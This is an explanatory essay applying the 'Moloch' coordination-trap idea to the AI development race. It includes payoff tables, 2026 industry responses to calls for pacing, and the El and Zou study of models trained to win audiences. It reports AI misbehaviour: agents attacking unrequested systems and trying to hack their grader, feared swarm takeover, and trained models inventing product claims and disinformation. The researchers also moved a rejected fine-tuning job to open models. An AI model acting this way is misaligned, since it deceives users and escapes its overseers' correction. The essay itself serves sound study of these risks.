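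On Alexander's lake, a locust would be a farmer who likes dirty water. The threat to pollute forever, which deters an ordinary farmer with a δ above 0.30, would encourage him. He would never sign Nintil's contract, so it would never take effect. A large enough fine might drive him out of business, but the others would have to impose it by force.

Less exotic differences could matter too. A competitor who is willing to lie, or who never considers whether a winning strategy causes suffering, has options that a more scrupulous one lacks. Carlsmith also thinks competition may gradually push agents towards locust values, since those that come to want power for its own sake may gain an advantage over those that want it for something else. Alexander had a similar worry when he wrote that rats racing to fill an island don't set aside a reserve for the rats who make art.

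It's hard to say how much weight the locusts deserve. Carlsmith admits it is a little like cheating that he can pick whichever value system would beat the good ones. The danger also depends on unsettled questions about space travel, such as whether those who reach a galaxy first could defend it with few resources. One commenter on the transcript put the probability that defenders have the advantage at perhaps 80 per cent. And a locust civilisation would probably have to be highly intelligent, so if consciousness comes with intelligence, its world might not be empty of value. Still, the example shows that evidence of people usually managing to cooperate can't settle the long-run question, because that evidence comes from competitors who had something to gain by cooperating.

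Carlsmith's remedy is to prevent such agents from arising, or from growing strong enough to matter. Somebody would need the power to limit what others may create, how fast they may expand and how many weapons they may build. He finds this frightening, because the same power could bring tyranny or permanent stagnation. In 2014 Alexander called a similar choice "a really hard problem". He thought central authority risks a Stalin, but complete freedom from it leaves everyone in the traps.

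## Does the Moloch idea fit the race to build AI?

In "Meditations on Moloch", Alexander expected technology to make the traps much worse, but hoped that a sufficiently intelligent AI might then end them.

Alexander argued that technology makes traps worse by weakening the limits on competition. Stimulants can reduce a slave's need for sleep, a tracker can stop his escape, and a robot needs neither food nor rest. Minds that run as software could copy themselves in moments and use up any surplus. As machines take over the work, businesses will need people less and have less reason to treat them decently. Alexander was less sure about coordination, which technology can help or hinder.

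### A gardener for the universe

Alexander wrote that the opposite of a trap is a garden, and that saving human values from competition means installing "a Gardener over the entire universe". The gardener would be a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any person, and it would share human values. No rival could undercut it, so it could keep the lake clean. He took the idea that people could build such a machine from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

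This replaces competition with concentrated power. Carlsmith, in an essay from his series on "otherness and control", notes that Alexander first calls the choice between a Stalin and the traps hard, then seems to choose the option that risks a Stalin. Alexander says he doesn't expect to be offered the job of ruling the universe but wouldn't object if he were. He would like it to go to humans, or at least to something that gets along with humans. But people built checks and balances partly because of rulers who wanted total control for a good purpose, and Carlsmith wants that experience to count here too.

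A human dictator would make a poor gardener because he has to keep his generals and officials loyal, so he never stops competing. A superintelligence might not need anyone's loyalty. That would free it from the traps, but then nobody could correct it if its values were slightly wrong.

The remedy also gives people a very strong reason to race, because if the first superintelligence ends all competition, whoever builds it decides which values survive.

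### From a blog post to a film

Liv Boeree recommended Alexander's essay on Twitter in November 2022 as "Long but worth it". In 2023 she and the physicist Max Tegmark helped bring the word "Moloch" into the public argument about AI, using it for the pressure on companies to race. Tegmark co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that published an open letter that year calling for a pause in AI development. The institute's podcast episode *Visualizing Moloch*, released on September 29, 2026 with guest Tom Cozens, is about a short film on the AI race. Someone who first hears the word there could easily think it means AI, much as earlier readers thought it meant capitalism.

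### When an AI race is a trap

In an AI race, companies or states compete to build more capable AI first and are under pressure to spend less time or effort on safety. The race is a trap like the lake if each developer gains by cutting safety whatever its rivals do, all of them would prefer that nobody cut it, and nobody can enforce an agreement not to. People who call the race Moloch often assume all three conditions hold, but the first two depend on what the developers believe and want.

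A small example with invented numbers shows the difference. Two equally able companies compete for a prize worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the loser. If both take care, or both rush, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning. If only one rushes, its chance rises to 90 per cent. Careful work is safe, but if the winner rushed, there is a 20 per cent chance of a disaster that destroys the prize.

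| The company | Its rival | Expected result if a disaster is no worse than losing | Expected result if a disaster also costs each company 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes care | Takes care | 50 | 50 |
| Rushes | Takes care | 72 | −18 |
| Takes care | Rushes | 10 | −80 |
| Rushes | Rushes | 40 | −60 |

If a disaster is no worse than losing, each side does better by rushing, whatever its rival does. Rushing raises its payoff from 50 to 72 against a careful rival and from 10 to 40 against a hasty one. Both sides therefore rush and get 40 each, when they could have had 50 each by being careful. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, and only something like a fine will stop them from rushing.

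If the companies take the danger seriously, and each counts a disaster as a loss of 500, then a company with a careful rival does much better by taking care too. But if the rival rushes, most of the danger is already there, and the company does slightly better by rushing as well. The game therefore has two equilibria, one where both take care and one where both rush, as in the country of electric shocks. Each company would hold back if it were confident that the other was holding back, so a reliable look inside the other's laboratory might be enough. With these odds, the game changes to this kind once the loss from a disaster exceeds about 122, which is not much more than the value of the prize.

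By contrast, a company that thinks there is no danger expects both companies to get 50 whether they rush or take care. It sees no loss from the race, so it has no reason to sign an agreement. If it is wrong, any disaster would result from its mistake about the technology, and better evidence would help more than an agreement.

Suppose a company expects to win an open race nine times in ten and thinks a disaster would be no worse than losing. The race is worth 72 to it. It would refuse a pause that let its rival catch up, which would be worth only 50, but would readily accept a slowdown that kept everyone in their present places, which would be worth 90. Its rival would get 8 from the race, 10 from the slowdown and 50 from the pause. Both would prefer the slowdown to the race, but they could argue for a long time about the terms.

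The University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy reports the result in the title *New Research Finds Competition Can Make the Race for Artificial General Intelligence Less Safe*. Artificial general intelligence is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. "Can" seems the right word in the title because, in the example, competition always makes the companies rush if they don't much mind a disaster. If they do mind, whether competition makes them rush depends on what they expect of each other.

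### The companies' year

In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. A company that stops alone is like a farmer who runs the only filter on the lake, so a company in a trap would be expected to drop such commitments. A company that simply wanted to win would be expected to do the same, so the decision is weak evidence either way.

Anthropic's chief executive gave much fuller reasons for slowing down together. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that commercial incentives could spur a race to the bottom and make AI's risks more acute. Two developments had changed his mind about speed. The first was that AI had begun to help build its successors, and progress had become drastically faster since roughly the summer. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems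 that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the program grading them. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked machines.

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. If he is right, the companies lost little by racing then. He now thinks one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk. The second condition for a trap, that everyone would gain from joint restraint, may therefore have become true only recently.

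Amodei's plan has three steps. First, outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, get the same sort of access as employees to check whether a company keeps its safety commitments. Companies in democratic countries then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step at once, but Amodei wrote that the second needs the whole industry. Anthropic's unwillingness to accept limits alone fits either column of the table, because in both a company does badly if it takes care while its rival rushes.

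Other leaders quickly said they agreed. In *Pacing the frontier*, a blog post from the day the essay came out, Reece (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that "we need to pace the frontier" and that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. In *Dario Is Right*, a personal newsletter, Grech (2026) reports that Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, wrote only "Dario is right". Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called this a rare moment of agreement among the major labs, though other forces were still pushing for speed.

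These replies are some evidence that the leading companies would prefer joint restraint, as did nearly every farmer on the lake when they signed Steve's pact. Altman's reply is better evidence than Musk's, because letting evaluators in burdens his company and outsiders can see whether he does it.

The White House disagreed. By Grech's account, President Trump said that pacing would give China an advantage, and on September 14 he called the premise a "sick conspiracy". He said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. If he meant it, he doubts the danger, so from his point of view there is no trap.

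His opposition matters because the companies may need the government's help to make a pact. Amodei warns that some coordination is legally difficult. *Coordinated Pausing*, an older proposal for AI developers, describes four ways to arrange a joint pause when a model turns out to have dangerous capabilities. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree among themselves to pause, hire one auditor whose findings would bind them all, or obey a law that required it. A major obstacle is antitrust law, which exists partly to stop companies from agreeing to compete less. It protects garment workers from a pact among their employers, but it could also hinder a pact to build AI more slowly.

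Between countries, it's even less clear that everyone wants joint restraint. In a paper on two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argued that democracies must lead in AI and should not squander their advantage over China in computing power. The countries could still be in a trap, since every player in a prisoner's dilemma would most like to be the only one who defects. It depends on whether each government prefers a slowdown that both can verify to a race that both run. A government that thinks its rival's victory would be as bad as a disaster may well prefer the race.

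People also disagree about whether the evaluators would achieve anything. In his newsletter post *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, objects to Amodei's comparison with banking, where supervisors work inside the banks. Bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties, and METR can't. On the lake this objection would be decisive, since each farmer could still gain $299 by turning off his filter if the inspector couldn't fine him. It is weaker if the companies are as frightened of a disaster as Amodei says he is, because then they mainly need to know that the others are being careful, so Karpf's objection partly depends on doubting that they are that frightened.

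### "The race made us do it"

A company in a trap can say that it has no choice, as Alexander said of the sweatshop owner. Amodei came close to saying this in an earlier essay. Quartz noted that he called the trillions of dollars at stake in AI a "trap". It also read the essay as a way to position his company.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei about the race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic is winning it. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, had estimated its potential market at $30 trillion, and had just made a profit two quarters in a row. Karpf adds that Amodei was not concerned enough to delay the share sale.

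The share sale by itself proves little, because a company that stays in the race needs money and its rivals will raise it if they can. Anthropic's profits and lead are better evidence, because they gave it something to spare, while Alexander's sweatshop owner has no choice because he has nothing to spare. Amodei has argued as much in his company's defence, writing in his second pacing essay that Anthropic had often given up revenue or substantial parts of its lead for the sake of its mission (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). If so, competition doesn't determine everything Anthropic does, and the company has to defend each of its choices.

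One of those choices was to enter the race. Alexander's farmers are already on the lake when the story begins, but Anthropic's founders started a new AI company knowing that the technology was dangerous. Amodei argues that staying out would deprive people of AI's benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers, while a careful company could start a "race to the top" in which rivals compete on safety. For example, he says that Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice persuaded them to join Anthropic, and that after a few such messages those companies become more interested in the practice.

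This is the same restraint that keeps the Ethiopian grower's coffee drinkable. Competitors look after something because people they need care about it. This probably works for practices that recruits can see. It can do much less for a precaution that nobody outside notices, or for one that makes a company fall behind in the race.

Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's example draws others into two races, one towards better practices and one towards superintelligence. He thinks this is not a good trade, because the better practices are still badly inadequate. He also thinks a company could set the same example from second place, so Anthropic might have kept most of its good influence without pushing the pace. That is hard to check, because nobody can see how fast the other companies would have gone without Anthropic.

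To his credit, Amodei asks for laws that would bind his own company, like the factory owner who welcomes a minimum wage. His second essay calls for compulsory testing, embedded evaluators and a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and he opposes using a federal law to weaken the states' rules or the companies' liability. But a leader would also choose a speed limit that keeps every company in its current position, and Amodei promises that pacing would not sacrifice "commercial advantage or the United States' lead". The race is a fair excuse for not stopping alone, but not a good one for joining or for choices that a profitable leader could afford to make differently.

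### Training a model to win customers

In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), Stanford researchers El and Zou looked for the same pressure in AI models themselves. They asked whether a language model that learns to win customers, votes or attention also becomes less honest.

They trained two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics on Amazon, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news stories. Each task had 1,024 examples for training and another 1,024 for testing. A third model, GPT-4o-mini, played an audience of twenty people with different biographies. Each compared two drafts, wrote down their thoughts and chose one.

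The researchers tried two training methods. In *rejection fine-tuning*, they trained the model to imitate the draft that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning behind it. In *text feedback*, they also trained the model to predict the audience's thoughts about both drafts. They then compared each trained model with its untrained version, and used GPT-4o to look for harmful content. The table gives some of their results for text feedback.

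| Model and task | Contests won against the untrained version | Harm | Messages with it before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
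| Llama, social media | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In one example, the untrained model left out what a watch case was made of, and the trained one described it as silicone, which isn't in the product description. In another, a model raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. Both happened even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful.

El and Zou summarise their findings as a 6.3 per cent rise in sales with 14.0 per cent more deceptive marketing, a 4.9 per cent gain in votes with 22.3 per cent more disinformation and 12.5 per cent more populist rhetoric, and a 7.5 per cent rise in social media engagement with 188.6 per cent more disinformation and 16.3 per cent more promotion of harmful behaviour. The gains are percentage points above an even split, while the harms are relative increases, often from a low base. Only the social media figures all come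 from one model trained in one way. The sales gain came from Llama trained with rejection fine-tuning, which raised deceptive marketing by only 5.7 per cent, while the 14.0 per cent increase came from training with text feedback. The election figures combine the vote gain from Llama with the increases in disinformation and populist rhetoric from Qwen.

The general pattern still holds, with exceptions. Harm rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm. The exception was Llama on social media, which gained attention while spreading less disinformation. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but hardly sold any better. When the researchers described the audience by traits such as age and income instead of by biography, populism and misrepresentation still rose, but election disinformation didn't change on average. Real people preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions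 in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 per cent.

This shows that training for approval can reward deception, but that is only part of a trap. In training, the two drafts came from the same model, so no rival had to make the same sacrifice to survive. If both sellers trained this way, they would be roughly level again and both pitches would be less honest, much as Alexander's principle predicts. But the customers would bear the loss. The sellers would end up worse off only if they valued honesty for its own sake or if buyers stopped believing any of them. The simulated buyers couldn't walk away or remember a bad purchase, though El and Zou suggest that real users might punish invented claims. An experiment on the full trap would train rival sellers against each other for many rounds and let disappointed customers leave.

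The researchers also ran into a restraint they hadn't planned to study. When they tried to train GPT-4o-mini on the election task, OpenAI's system rejected the job because of its content. The system had no similar rule for sales or social media, and the researchers still ran the election training on Qwen and Llama, which anyone can download.
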